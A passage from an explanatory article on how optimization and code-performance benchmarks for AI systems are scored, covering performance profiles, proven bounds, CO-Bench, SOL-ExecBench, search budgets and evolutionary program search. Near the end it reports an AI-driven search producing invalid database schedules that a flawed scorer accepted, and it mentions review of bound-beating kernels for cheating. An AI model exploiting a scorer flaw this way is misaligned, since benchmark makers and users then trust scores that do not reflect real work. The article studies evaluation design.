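| PAR-2 (failure counts as 2,000 seconds) | 480 | 560 |
| PAR-10 (failure counts as 10,000 seconds) | 2,080 | 1,360 |

The order changes when the penalty passes 2.8 times the limit. Whether to set it higher or lower than that is a value judgment for the test maker, because the penalty determines how much waiting time one more solved instance is worth. An airline that needs a crew schedule every morning might prefer Q, while a researcher who can skip an awkward case might prefer P.

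Failures also make speedups hard to average. If a wrong program is given a speedup of 0, one failure reduces the geometric mean of the whole test to 0. Counting it as 1 is reasonable if the user can detect the error and keep the original program, but then a system that breaks every program scores the same as one that changes nothing. KernelBench's fast_p avoids the problem by counting successes instead of averaging speedups, so a wrong kernel counts toward the total number of kernels but not as a success.

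Counting can also discard almost all the useful information. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Software Engineering* page reduces each ALE-Bench result to whether the judge accepted the program. The top models, from the GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 families, score between 0.995 and 1. The judge accepted nearly all their programs, so the scores barely distinguish them.

### Performance profiles

A *performance profile* is a graph that shows results at many thresholds. It became popular after Dolan and Moré proposed it in *Benchmarking Optimization Software with Performance Profiles* (2002) as a way to compare solvers. They noted that most comparisons at the time were tables with a figure for every solver on every problem, which readers had to interpret on their own. *Best practices for comparing optimization algorithms* (2017) credits Grishagin, and Strongin and Sergeyev, with earlier versions that Dolan and Moré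 apparently didn't know of.

To draw a profile, the test maker first divides each solver's running time on an instance by the shortest time that any solver needed there. The result is 1 for the fastest solver and 3 for one that took three times as long. A failure counts as an infinitely large ratio. Then, for each factor τ (the Greek letter tau), the test maker calculates

ρ(τ) = (instances where the solver's ratio is at most τ) / (all instances)

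and plots ρ against τ, with one curve per solver. The curve can only rise or stay level. At τ = 1 its height is the share of instances on which the solver was fastest, ties included. At the far right it is the share that the solver finished at all. A solver with a low start and a high end is rarely the quickest but seldom fails. *Best practices for comparing optimization algorithms* regards this combination of speed and success rate in one picture as the main advantage.

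Objective values can replace running times. Many optimization tests for AI systems give every entrant the same time and compare only the quality of their solutions. Researchers who study black-box optimization, where a solver can only try inputs and observe the resulting values, often fix the number of trials instead. *Benchmarking Optimization Algorithms with Quality Profiles and Test Set Profiles* (2026) describes a related graph, the accuracy profile, as suited mostly to that setting.

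According to Dolan and Moré, performance profiles remove the influence of a small number of problems on the comparison. A single extreme result can indeed move a curve by no more than one instance's share, however extreme it is. But the profile still depends on who else took part, because every ratio uses the best entrant's result. With the costs of A, B and C, the shares come out as follows:

| Within this factor of the best | A, without C | B, without C | A, with C | B, with C |
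|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 67% | 33% | 0% |
| 1.1 | 33% | 100% | 33% | 33% |
| 1.2 | 100% | 100% | 33% | 33% |
| 10 | 100% | 100% | 33% | 100% |
| 12 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Without C in the test, B's curve is never below A's. With C included, A's curve is higher at the left edge, the two are level from 1.1 until just below 10, and B's is higher only after that. A reader who looked at the first part of the graph would probably rank A above B.

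In *A Note on Performance Profiles for Benchmarking Software*, Gould and Scott used data from a real application and a small artificial example to show that adding or removing a solver can change the apparent order of the others in a performance profile. A profile of many solvers shows which one is most often within a given factor of the best, but it doesn't reliably show how the second and third compare.

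To compare two solvers, the test maker can draw a new profile from those two alone. But pairwise comparisons don't always yield a ranking. If lower scores are better and, on three instances, solver A scores 1, 2 and 3, B scores 2, 3 and 1, and C scores 3, 1 and 2, then A beats B on two instances, B beats C on two, and C beats A on two.

### Steady quality, rare wins and large instances

Suppose one AI system makes each of ten programs 1.5 times as fast, while a second makes one program 20 times as fast and the other nine no faster. The second system has the higher arithmetic mean speedup, 2.9 to 1.5. The first has the higher geometric mean, 1.5 to 1.35, and the higher score under the relative rule, 9.08 to 7.00. Under the rank-based rule, the first system ranks higher on nine of the ten programs.

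Contestants who know the scoring rule will adapt their work to it. Under an absolute rule, they benefit from concentrating on the instances with the largest values, since a 1% improvement there can add more to the total than doubling the quality of a small instance's solution. A relative rule makes small instances worth the effort, but a breakthrough on any instance can earn at most one point. Rank-based scoring ignores margins, so on a minimization problem, an entrant who halves the best value gains nothing over one who barely beats it. But in the middle of a crowded field, a tiny improvement can move an entrant up a hundred places.

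If the aim is to find rare breakthroughs, as in mathematics, the erratic system may be more valuable, and any average is a poor summary. For routine use, most people would want the steady system.

None of these rules can make up for a badly chosen set of instances. *Benchmarking that Matters* (Kononova, van Stein and colleagues, 2025) criticizes averaging over collections that nobody designed to be representative. The paper is about problems with continuous or mixed variables, but its argument also applies to routing and similar combinatorial tasks. In BBOB, a popular collection of mathematical test functions, one function is shaped like a round bowl and another like an extremely stretched one. Comparing a solver's results on the two shows how much the stretching slows it down, which an average would hide. An engineer with one expensive problem to solve has little use for the overall winner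 and would do better to look at the results on the most similar problems.

### Uncertainty with few instances

The erratic system's mean speedup of 2.9 depends on one program, and a test maker can measure how fragile that mean is with a method called the *bootstrap*. A computer repeatedly draws ten programs at random from the original ten, allowing repeats, and recalculates the mean for each of thousands of draws. About 35% of the draws leave out the program with the 20-fold speedup, and in those the erratic system's mean is 1.0, below the steady system's 1.5. The middle 95% of the means run from 1.0 to 6.7. Reporting this interval with the mean is far more honest than reporting 2.9 alone.

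When two systems have attempted the same instances, the test maker should compare them instance by instance. Their separate intervals can overlap widely just because some instances are harder than others, even if one system wins nearly every time. Counting wins gives a rough check. If two systems were equally good and never tied, one or the other would win all three instances in a set of three a quarter of the time. The chance that one system wins every instance drops below 5% only with six or more instances. B's two wins out of three against A are therefore no evidence that B would win on new instances.

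Running a model again on the same instances shows how much its results vary by chance, but doesn't show how it would do on other instances. Similarly, testing it on many instances of one problem doesn't show how it would do on other problems. An AtCoder contest may have hundreds or thousands of test cases, which measure a program's quality on the contest's problem precisely, but ALE-Bench has only 40 problems. To estimate how an AI system would do on a new problem, a bootstrap has to resample whole problems rather than single cases, which usually makes the confidence interval much wider.

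## How far is a solution from the best possible?

Rankings and reference solutions show how a result compares with other results, but not how much it could still be improved. A routing program that beats every rival by 10% may still produce routes twice as long as necessary, and one that only ties with its rivals may already have reached the optimum. To tell these cases apart, test makers need a *bound*, a proven limit that no feasible solution can pass. For a minimization problem, this is a lower bound, meaning the optimum can't be smaller than it.

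### Proving a bound without finding the optimum

Most bounds start from a *relaxation*, the same problem with some of its constraints removed. Every feasible solution to the original problem is also feasible in the relaxed one, so the relaxed problem's optimum is at least as good as the original's. If the relaxed problem is easy to solve, its optimum is a bound that takes little computation to find.

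The van's delivery round has five addresses, counting the depot, and uses two legs at each one. We can find a lower bound on its length by adding up the two shortest legs at every address, even if those legs don't form a round. They are 3 and 4 blocks at the depot, 6 and 7 at A, 4 and 5 at B, 3 and 5 at C, and 5 and 6 at D, which makes 48 in total. Adding up a real round this way counts every leg twice, once from each end, so no round can be shorter than half of 48, or 24 blocks. The shortest round is 26 blocks, so the bound is close but doesn't prove that 26 is optimal.

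*Linear-programming duality* is a more systematic method. A linear program is an optimization problem whose variables may take fractional values and whose objective and constraints only add up multiples of those variables. Computers can solve very large ones. Every linear program has a dual, a second linear program whose feasible solutions each give a bound on the original. For the van, the dual sets a toll at each address so that no two addresses' tolls add up to more than the distance between them. If the van pays the tolls at both ends of every leg, it pays no more in total than the number of blocks it drives. A full round pays each address's toll twice, so twice the sum of the tolls is a lower bound on its length. Tolls of 2 at the depot, 5 at A, 2 at B, 1 at C and 3 at D obey the rule and add up to 13, so every round has at least 26 blocks. Anyone can confirm this with ten additions,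 one for each pair of addresses, without examining any alternative rounds.

Duality often leaves a gap on harder problems. *Branch and bound* narrows it by splitting the problem into cases and discarding any case whose bound shows that it can't improve on a solution already found. Suppose the solver has the 26-block round and only the simple two-leg bound. It can split the rounds by whether the van drives directly between the depot and C. If the van doesn't, the depot's two shortest legs are 4 and 7 and C's are 5 and 6, which raises the bound from 24 to 27.5. That is more than 26, so the solver can discard this case, which contains half of the twelve rounds. It then splits the other half on another leg and continues until no remaining case could contain a shorter round. If it runs out of time first, the weakest bound among the open cases is still a valid bound for the whole problem. The Waterloo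 team's proof for the Korean bars combined linear programs with branch and bound on a far larger scale.

### The gap to the record and the gap to the bound

Suppose a program finds a tour of length 105, the best-known tour has length 100, and someone has proved a lower bound of 98. The *primal gap* is the distance to the best-known value, (105 − 100)/100, or 5%. The *optimality gap* is the distance to the bound, (105 − 98)/98, or about 7.1%. The shortest tour is between 98 and 100 long, so the program's tour is between 5% and about 7.1% longer than necessary.

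Both gaps can change while the tour stays the same. If another team finds a tour of length 99, the primal gap rises to 6.1%. If someone then proves that no tour can be shorter than 99, the optimality gap falls to 6.1%, and both gaps equal the true gap. The optimality gap also depends on the formula used. Many commercial solvers divide by the value of the solution found instead of by the bound, which gives 6.7% instead of 7.1%.

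A primal gap is far easier to obtain because it needs only a published record, not a proof. *FrontierCO*, a benchmark on which classical solvers, neural networks and language-model agents attempt eight kinds of problem, scores them all by their gap to the best-known solution. It separates instances that existing methods can solve from open ones. For the solvable instances, the best-known solution should be the optimum, so the measured gap should equal the true gap. The true gap may be larger on open instances, where a solver with a measured gap of zero may still be some way from the optimum.

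### CO-Bench and the best-known value

*CO-Bench* (Sun, Feng and colleagues, 2025) also compares solutions with published records. Its 36 problems come mainly from OR-Library, an archive that operations researchers have been adding to for over thirty years, and include cutting shapes from sheets of material, loading containers, scheduling aircraft landings and assigning crews. An AI agent receives a problem description and some development instances, on which it may test up to 64 candidate programs. Its best program then gets ten seconds on one processor core for each test instance, which is usually too short to find a provably optimal solution.

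The published formula takes the program's objective value and the best-known value and divides the smaller by the larger. If the best-known value is 100, a tour of length 105 scores 0.952, and so does a cargo worth 95.2. A program that crashes, runs out of time or breaks a constraint scores 0 on that instance. The benchmark averages the scores within each problem and then across the 36 problems.

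To set a human baseline, Sun and colleagues spent up to 30 minutes on each problem themselves, using any software they liked, including search engines and AI. They scored 0.8025, while the best agent, a version of FunSearch running on OpenAI's o3-mini, scored 0.8423. A simpler agent that kept revising its best program so far beat the human result on 25 of the 36 problems.

These figures, from early 2025, are weaker evidence about human skill than they seem, because half an hour is very little time for a problem on which specialists have spent careers. In the conference version, Sun, Feng and colleagues (2026) call the baseline a "classical solver" instead of a human expert. The team spent about 30 minutes per problem choosing among existing solvers and tuning their settings, and the baseline scored 0.797. An agent that beats it has done better than a quick, competent use of existing software.

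An average of 0.80 also includes failures, which count as 0, so it doesn't mean that the solutions were 20% worse than the record. The human programs produced valid solutions on every test instance for only 22 of the 36 problems. A program that scores 0.95 on every instance gets the same average as one that matches the record on 95 instances out of 100 and fails on the other five. For this reason, Sun and colleagues also report the share of instances on which a program gets above 99% of the reference score, which was 45% for the revising agent and 39% for the human baseline.

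The agents surpassed the best-known solutions on three problems, but the published formula can never give a score above 1. If the record is a tour of length 100, a tour of 98 scores 0.98, slightly less than a tie, even though it beats the record. *SpecEvo* (Ha, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) explains that the benchmark's code instead divides the record by the result when the goal is to minimize and the result by the record when the goal is to maximize, with no cap, so the tour of 98 scores 1.02.

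Some ratios in their own experiments are much higher. SpecEvo is a search system in which cheap language models write most of the candidate programs and an expensive one occasionally redirects them. On one CO-Bench problem, its average score was 1.33, a third above the recorded best. The task, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CO-Bench* page, is to fit as many circles of different sizes as possible into a larger circle. A margin that large suggests a weak record, or perhaps a fault in the scorer, at least as much as a breakthrough. On a related problem, where the aim is to cover as much area as possible, all six systems that Ha and colleagues tested scored above 1, so the recorded best is a poor estimate of the optimum.

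Uncapped ratios also affect the ranking. SpecEvo's average over the 36 problems was 0.05 higher than that of OpenEvolve, an earlier system, and about a fifth of that lead came from the circle problem alone. Capping ratios at 1 would prevent this but hide real improvements on the record. A test maker with a proven bound for each instance could avoid this dilemma by scoring against the bound, since no valid solution could then score above 1.

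### The hardware limit in SOL-ExecBench

Running times have bounds of another kind, which come from the machine. A processor can do only so many arithmetic operations per second and can move only so much data to and from its memory. The *roofline model* turns these two rates into a minimum running time. Lin, Modi and colleagues (2026), in *SOL-ExecBench*, a benchmark that NVIDIA released in March 2026, use it to judge GPU kernels:

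T_SOL = max(arithmetic operations / peak arithmetic rate, bytes moved / peak memory rate)

SOL stands for "speed of light". The formula takes the larger of the two times because a processor can compute and move data simultaneously, so ideally the faster activity adds no time. One of the kernels multiplies two matrices and adds a third. It must move about 126 megabytes, which takes roughly 0.016 milliseconds on NVIDIA's B200 processor, but its arithmetic takes 0.06 milliseconds at full speed, so the bound is 0.06 milliseconds. Like the van's 24 blocks, this bound comes from a relaxation, because it ignores startup delays and everything else that keeps the processor from running at its peak rate.

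A program called SOLAR calculates the bounds. It traces the PyTorch code for a task, rewrites each operation in a standard mathematical notation, and counts the operations and bytes. If an operation is unfamiliar, a language model writes the conversion, and SOLAR compares the converted version's results with the original's. SOLAR counts bytes as if the kernel fused all its operations. It can also account for limited on-chip memory, which forces a kernel to fetch some data more than once and so raises the bound.

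The benchmark has 235 problems. Lin and colleagues had a language model extract 7,400 pieces of computation from 124 AI models, including language, image, audio and video models, and then selected a varied subset. The problems consist of 94 single operations, 82 larger blocks of several operations, 33 tasks with low-precision numbers and 26 kernels for running finished language models. Most problems come with 16 different input sizes.

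The score places a kernel's running time T_k relative to the bound and to the time T_b of a baseline program:

S = (T_b − T_SOL) / ((T_k − T_SOL) + (T_b − T_SOL))

Suppose the bound is 50 microseconds, the baseline takes 100 and the new kernel takes 75. The score is 50/(25 + 50), or 0.67. Matching the baseline always gives 0.5, and reaching the bound gives 1.

| Running time (microseconds) | Speedup over baseline | Share of the gap closed | Score |
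|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.50 | −200% | 0.25 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0% | 0.50 |
| 75 | 1.33 | 50% | 0.67 |
| 60 | 1.67 | 80% | 0.83 |
| 50 | 2.00 | 100% | 1.00 |

A kernel with wrong outputs scores 0, and the overall score is the arithmetic mean over all problems. The mean is reasonable because no problem can score more than 1.

Lin and colleagues tested the scale with their own system of AI agents. Several agents worked on each problem independently, and in each round they could build on any valid kernel from earlier rounds. With the original PyTorch code as the baseline, the fastest kernels had a median score of 0.732. A kernel with this score has closed about 63% of the gap between PyTorch and the hardware limit. The median was lowest for single operations, at 0.688, and highest for the language-model kernels, at 0.789.

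Lin and colleagues compared each kernel's speedup over PyTorch, the measure that KernelBench uses, with its remaining distance from the bound, T_k/T_SOL. On logarithmic scales the correlation was 0.10, or almost none. A kernel can be ten times as fast as the PyTorch version and still take more than ten times the minimum time the hardware allows. This is possible because speedup multiplied by remaining distance equals the PyTorch code's distance from the bound. If the PyTorch code takes 100 times as long as the bound, a tenfold speedup leaves a factor of ten. If it takes only 1.5 times as long, no kernel can achieve a speedup greater than 1.5.

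Lin and colleagues also report that their score has a 0.98 correlation with the share of the gap closed, compared with only 0.81 for speedup. This is weak support for the score because, with the same baseline, the score is an exact function of the share closed, 1/(2 − share), so the correlation was certain to be high. The case for the score depends on the bound, and a test maker could just as well report the share closed, which is easier to interpret.

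A kernel's score can change even when the bound is fixed, because the baseline can change. For future submissions, Lin and colleagues use the agents' best kernels as the baseline instead of PyTorch, and they may later replace those with faster ones. If the baseline in the example dropped from 100 to 75 microseconds, the 75-microsecond kernel's score would fall from 0.67 to 0.50.

### CANN Bench and a different chip

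Huawei's *CANN Bench* (Gao, Pan and colleagues, July 2026) applies the same formula to the company's Ascend 910B2 processor. Gao, Pan and colleagues wanted a limit that, unlike KernelBench's PyTorch baseline, doesn't shift with each software release.

Their bound is more detailed than the basic roofline. The Ascend chip has six kinds of unit that work simultaneously: one for matrix arithmetic, one for other arithmetic, and four that move data. A programmer can divide up the work among them in many ways, for example by cutting the matrices into larger or smaller tiles. For each arrangement, the busiest unit sets the minimum time, and the bound is the lowest such minimum:

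T_HW = minimum over arrangements of (maximum over units of the unit's working time)

Suppose one arrangement keeps the matrix unit busy for 40 microseconds and a data-moving unit busy for 70, while another keeps them busy for 55 and 60. Neither arrangement can finish before its busiest unit does, so the first takes at least 70 microseconds, the second takes at least 60, and the bound is 60. Across the benchmark's 1,060 public test cases, which cover 53 operations, data movement sets the limit in 63%, general arithmetic in 26% and matrix arithmetic in 11%. An agent that only reduced the amount of arithmetic would therefore not remove the bottleneck in most cases.

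For each operation, CANN Bench gives a program 20 points for compiling, up to 30 for correct outputs and up to 50 for its performance score. A correct kernel that only matches the baseline gets 75 points out of 100, and the 75-microsecond kernel from the earlier example would get about 83. SOL-ExecBench would give these two kernels 0.50 and 0.67, so the same difference in speed looks smaller on CANN Bench's scale. Gao and colleagues published the scale without results for any AI agent, so it is too early to say how well it separates strong agents from weak ones.

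### When a bound misleads

A bound helps only if it is reasonably close to the optimum. No packing of polyominoes can cover more than 100% of its rectangle, but that doesn't show whether the human expert's 87% in FrontierCS was nearly the best possible or could have been 95%. A trained model can't be more than 100% accurate either, but noise in the data may make even 90% impossible. For this reason, *A Closer Look at Agentic BBO* (2026), a study of language-model agents on black-box problems, uses different scales for different tasks. For mathematical test functions, the top of the scale is the known optimum. Tuning databases, tuning machine-learning settings and arranging large components on a chip have no known optimum to use. The scale for these tasks is based mainly on the best starting value and the result of a standard statistical search method with the same budget, and it continues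 past them along an exponential curve.

A loose bound makes good solutions look worse than they are. The optimal 26-block round has an optimality gap of 8.3% when measured against the two-leg bound of 24. Someone who knew only that bound might spend weeks looking for an improvement that doesn't exist. Kernel bounds can be loose too, because a processor slows down when it gets too hot or reaches its power limit, so some kernels may never be able to reach the theoretical rate. At a SOL score of 0.8, a quarter of the original gap remains. A better programmer might be able to close it, or no further improvement might be possible.

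Bounds can also be wrong. A roofline bound counts the operations in a particular description of the task, and a cleverer method may need fewer. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that SOLAR uses the shapes of the inputs but not their values. In the KernelBench task with a diagonal matrix, for example, the fast kernel skipped all the multiplications by zero, so a bound that included them could have been too high. The CANN Bench bound is a minimum over only the arrangements that its designers considered, so a real kernel can beat it if they missed a better one. Gao and colleagues state that no real implementation can beat the bound, but they leave scores above 1 uncapped, and each one triggers a review for a faulty bound, a modeling error or cheating. SOL-ExecBench likewise treats a kernel that beats its bound as a reason to investigate.

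Solutions usually get harder to improve as they approach the optimum. On random maps, always driving to the nearest unvisited customer typically gives a tour about 25% longer than the shortest one. Repeatedly reversing stretches of the tour takes a few more lines of code and reduces the excess to about 5%. Getting below 1% requires far more elaborate programs. A linear gap gives the same credit for going from 25% to 24% as for going from 1% to 0%. The SOL score gives more credit close to the limit. In the example, the first 25 microseconds saved add 0.17 and the next 25 add 0.33. However, Lin and colleagues chose this curve for its simplicity and did not base it on data about how much harder the last microseconds are to save.

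## How much of a result is due to search budget?

A program that comes close to its bound may owe its success to a good method or simply to a large number of tries. The van's delivery round shows how far tries alone can go. Of the twelve possible rounds, one is 26 blocks long, two are 28, six are 30, two are 32 and one is 34. A program that picks a round at random, with no method at all, averages 30 blocks. If it can pick several times and submit the shortest round, its average improves:

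| Random picks | Average length of the shortest | Chance of finding the optimum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.0 | 8% |
| 5 | 27.8 | 35% |
| 10 | 27.0 | 58% |
| 50 | 26.0 | 99% |

If each try succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *k* tries succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. A model that beats a record once in a thousand tries on average has a 95% chance of beating it at least once in 3,000 tries.

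### What a budget should state

The *search budget* is everything used to find a solution. Reporting only one part of it can make a large search look small.

| Part of the budget | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Scorer calls | Each call is another chance to raise the best score. |
| Wall-clock time | Independent tries can run side by side, but a chain of revisions has to wait for each result. |
| Tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes) | A model can think longer about each candidate without using more scorer calls. |
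| Money | It puts different models on one scale, but the scale moves when prices change. |
| Number of runs | The best of five $20 runs costs $100. |
| Human tuning | Experts may have put hints in the prompt or restricted the search to a promising region. |

Two systems can have equal budgets by one of these measures and very different budgets by another. In *TurboEvolve*, Yang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had two search systems each score 800 programs on the same mathematical problem. OpenEvolve, which requests one program per model call, made 800 calls, which cost $16.49. TurboEvolve, which requests several per call, averaged 204 calls and $5.39.

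### How language models search for programs

FunSearch, AlphaEvolve and OpenEvolve run much the same loop. It starts with a scorer and a simple working program. The software prompts a language model with this program to get a better version. It runs the new program under time and memory limits, scores it and adds it to a collection. Then it prompts the model to improve a program from the collection, usually one of the best. Researchers call this *evolutionary search* because it alternates between variation and selection.

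Much of the design work goes into choosing which program to improve next. *CODEEVOLVE* (Assumpção, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source system that often chooses with a probability inversely proportional to rank. In a collection of three programs, the best has a 55% chance, the second 27% and the third 18%. At other times the system chooses at random, so that it doesn't use the whole budget refining one idea. It also keeps several separate collections, called islands, and occasionally copies good programs from one to another.

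### Plain sampling as a control

These refinements are useful only if a search with them beats a search without them on the same budget. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) tested this with two simple controls. In independent sampling, the model gets the same prompt every time, without any earlier results, and only the best program counts. In sequential sampling, the model writes 20 programs, then 20 more with three of the earlier programs and their scores in the prompt. The software picks those three at random from the programs that ran without errors, so it doesn't favor higher-scoring ones.

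Gideoni and colleagues compared the controls with ShinkaEvolve, an open-source evolutionary system, on nine mathematical problems from the AlphaEvolve paper. Each method had a budget of $20 per problem for Gemini 2.5 models, and all received prompts with little expert knowledge. Independent sampling beat ShinkaEvolve on two problems and tied on two, while sequential sampling beat it on four and tied on two. Because the experiments were expensive, ShinkaEvolve was run only once per problem, so luck may have decided some of these results. Even so, they suggest that the more elaborate system does not have a large advantage.

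Both controls also scored higher than ShinkaEvolve on eight of ten ALE-Bench problems, with 50 programs per method. On ten Kaggle competitions, with 24 hours for each, sequential sampling at least matched a purpose-built system called AIDE on six, but independent sampling did so on only two. The model's first programs for these competitions almost never ran, so Gideoni and colleagues had to give both controls some feedback by adding a debugging step.

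Sequential sampling also matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on four of the nine mathematical problems. AlphaEvolve's budget is unknown but was probably much larger than $20. One of the other five problems is to find how many equal spheres can touch a central one in 11 dimensions. AlphaEvolve reached 593, one more than the previous record, while both controls stopped at 438. Without knowing AlphaEvolve's budget or the full extent of the human help, nobody can tell how much of that difference came from the search method.

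Human help can affect the result. ShinkaEvolve's usual prompt for packing 26 circles into a square includes hints, such as placing larger circles near the center. ShinkaEvolve reached its published result in all three runs with this prompt, but in only one of three with a sparser prompt. This is weak evidence, since a difference this favorable to the hints would occur one time in five even if they had no effect. But the same hints made both controls do worse, which suggests that people had tuned the hints to ShinkaEvolve's mistakes.

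A change to the search space had a much clearer effect. In one problem, the program chooses the coefficients of a function to make the bound it proves as low as possible. AlphaEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and both controls all lowered the bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues then rewrote the problem to allow eight terms in the function instead of four, and scaled the terms to avoid numerical errors. ShinkaEvolve and the controls all reached 0.3482 for the same $20. Rewriting the problem therefore lowered the bound about twenty times as much as searching the original version had.

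Search methods can produce different results on the same budget. On a different version of this problem, Yang and colleagues compared requesting several programs in one call with requesting the same number in separate calls, scoring about 800 programs each way. The average bound was 0.331 with joint requests and 0.347 with separate ones, a difference several times the typical variation between runs. In a joint request, the model could deliberately make its programs different from each other. Assumpção and colleagues also report that their system found the best solution on six of nine problems when compared with OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve, using the same model and budget.

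### Rankings that change with the budget

Even a comparison at equal budgets may hold only for the budget the researchers chose. *Evolution or Illusion* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) tested three evolutionary strategies on five tasks, all with GPT-5 mini. Each strategy had 40 separate runs, or seeds, per task, and each run had 200 iterations, with one program proposed per iteration.

They used the logs to calculate what smaller budgets would have achieved. Suppose four runs end with scores of 1, 2, 3 and 10. The better score in each of the six possible pairs averages 6.33, compared with an average of 4 for a single run. The same calculation works for any number of runs, stopped after any number of iterations.

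In the Cloudcast task, programs plan how to send data to many destinations in the cloud at low cost. The ranking of the strategies depended on the number of runs:

| Strategy | Average score of one run (thousandths) | Best of 40 runs (thousandths) |
|---|---|---|
| AdaEvolve | 1.50 (first) | 1.59 (second) |
| OpenEvolve | 1.33 (second) | 1.52 (third) |
| EvoX | 1.19 (third) | 1.82 (first) |

A strategy with a lower average score can overtake a rival if its scores vary more and only the best of several runs counts. Suppose one strategy's scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 55 and a standard deviation of 5, while another's have a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10. On a single run, the first scores 5 points higher on average. If each keeps the best of ten runs, the second leads by an average of 65.4 to 62.7, and with a hundred runs it leads by 75.1 to 67.5.

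For Cloudcast, the 40-run column is less reliable than the one-run column. The one-run figure averages 40 runs, but the 40-run figure is the score of the single best program the strategy produced, so another 40 runs might put a different strategy first. The leader also changed on only two of the five tasks, Cloudcast and a geometry problem, and EvoX's final lead on the geometry problem was less than 1%. The study is therefore stronger evidence against ranking strategies by one run than for any particular ranking at 40 runs.

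The best way to divide a budget also varied by strategy. With about 800 proposals for a task that involved scheduling work for language-model servers, EvoX did best with four runs of 196 iterations, and OpenEvolve with 36 runs of 22. Giving every strategy one long run would put OpenEvolve at a disadvantage. AdaEvolve's large gain over a single GPT-5 call on FrontierCS reflects both its method and its 49 extra calls.

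More runs also make a search more likely to find a flaw in the scorer. In two of AdaEvolve's 40 runs on a task about ordering database transactions, the search produced schedules with most of the transactions missing, and the scorer accepted them. A single run would have had a 95% chance of missing this flaw.

### Scoring the whole search

A test maker can score the search at every moment instead of choosing one stopping point. Operations researchers developed a standard way to do this for *mixed-integer programs*, linear programs in which some variables must be whole numbers. Solvers for these programs contain heuristics that look for good solutions early. Berthold's talk *Measuring the Impact of Primal Heuristics* cites three solvers whose heuristics shortened the time to a proven optimum by only 6% to 15%. That time depends mostly on proving that no better solution exists, so it understates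 the value of heuristics to the many users who need a good solution long before then.

Other simple measures also have faults. As the textbook chapter *Introduction and Concepts* explains, the time to the first solution does not reflect that solution's quality. In 23 of 87 instances in a standard collection, setting every variable to its lowest value, or every variable to its highest, gives a feasible solution, but typically a useless one, such as producing nothing. The time to reach the optimum does not take into account a nearly optimal solution found much earlier. The time to come within, say, 1% of the optimum depends on an arbitrary threshold.

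Berthold's alternative, the *primal integral*, adds up the primal gap over the whole search:

primal integral = sum of (gap × time for which the solver had that gap)

The gap is 1 until the solver has a feasible solution and 0 once it has an optimal one. Between those points, a common formula for the gap in minimization problems with positive costs is (current value − optimum)/current value. Dividing the integral of the gap over time by the time limit gives the average gap, and lower is better.

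Suppose the optimum is 80 and the limit is 100 seconds. Solver U finds a solution with value 100 after 10 seconds, which is a gap of 0.2, and the optimum after 90. Solver V finds nothing until it reaches the optimum at 60 seconds. U's integral is 10 × 1 + 80 × 0.2 = 26, and V's is 60 × 1 = 60. Their average gaps are 0.26 and 0.60, although V reached the optimum 30 seconds earlier. U is the better choice for someone who may have to stop the search at any moment.

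The optimization-software company GAMS uses this measure in *Expanding the focus introducing the MIPfeas benchmark* (2026), which covers 233 instances with a limit of 600 seconds each. The penalty before the first feasible solution is 2 instead of 1. In the October 2026 results, NVIDIA's cuOpt averaged 0.067 and the open-source solver HiGHS averaged 0.305. However, HiGHS proved optimality on 128 instances and cuOpt on 86. Each solver ran once per instance with its default settings.

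*A Closer Look at Agentic BBO* applies a similar idea to language-model agents, but counts evaluations of the objective instead of seconds. After each evaluation, it converts the best value so far to a quality between 0 and 1. The score is

S = 0.7 × (average quality over all evaluations) + 0.3 × (final quality)

Suppose an agent has four evaluations, and its best quality so far after each one is 0.2, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.8. The average is 0.55, so with 70% of the weight on the average and 30% on the final value, the score is 0.625. An agent with values of 0, 0, 0 and 0.9 finds a better solution but scores only 0.43. The 70/30 weighting is a judgment about how much an early result is worth. For a chip design that a company will manufacture for years, it may reward early progress too much.

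Under this rule, thinking, running code and using tools don't count toward the budget. This makes sense when each evaluation represents an expensive experiment, but it can hide large differences in cost. In a five-task comparison with one run per task, GPT-6 Astra scored 0.591 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 0.584, although GPT-6 Astra's tokens cost far more.

### Experimental compute in TasteVal

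*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures how much computation a person and a model need to reach the same result, rather than how good a result is after a fixed amount of computation. It has eight machine-learning research tasks, such as choosing training data for a language model. The person or model being tested, called the Researcher, only designs experiments and interprets the results. A separate AI agent, the same for everyone, writes the code and runs it on one Nvidia H100 processor. Each attempt ends after 40 hours of processor use or 120 hours of wall-clock time, whichever comes first.

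The *compute multiplier* compares two attempts at the final score of the weaker one:

compute multiplier = (expert's processor hours to reach the score) / (model's processor hours to reach it)

The weaker attempt counts as having used all 40 hours. If a model reaches the expert's final score after 20 hours, the model's multiplier is 40/20, or 2. If the expert passes the model's final score after 10 hours, the model's multiplier is 10/40, or 0.25.

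Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, at least two for each task, and paid them to study the relevant literature beforehand. Each model made six attempts per task. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier, 2.30, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The interval is wide mainly because there were few tasks, and the multipliers often differed greatly between them. In one respect, the comparison favored the experts, because the human baseline is the best expert attempt on each task, while a model's multiplier is an average over all its attempts.

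The multiplier of leading models has doubled about every 3 months since December 2025, while the quality of their final results, measured against the experts', has doubled every 14.6 months. The two rates can differ this much because progress usually slows during a search. If an expert spends the last 20 hours on a tiny improvement, a model that is only slightly better can reach the same score in half the time.

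The models won without inventing new techniques. Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI system classify 540 of the models' final submissions, and it found no component that was new to the literature in those or in the experts' submissions. Most of the experts' submissions combined known techniques, as the stronger AI submissions usually did.

The budget doesn't count tokens, so it doesn't limit how much a model thinks between experiments. When Jaffe and Sherburn made Claude Opus 5.0 think longer while its experiments ran, its efficiency rose by an estimated 38% and the total cost by 53%. The interval for the efficiency gain includes zero, but efficiency also rose across the model's lower thinking settings. Even so, an attempt by Opus 5.5 cost only $282 on average, including the processor, while an expert's cost $9,123, mostly in salary.

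### Equal budgets or cheap trials?

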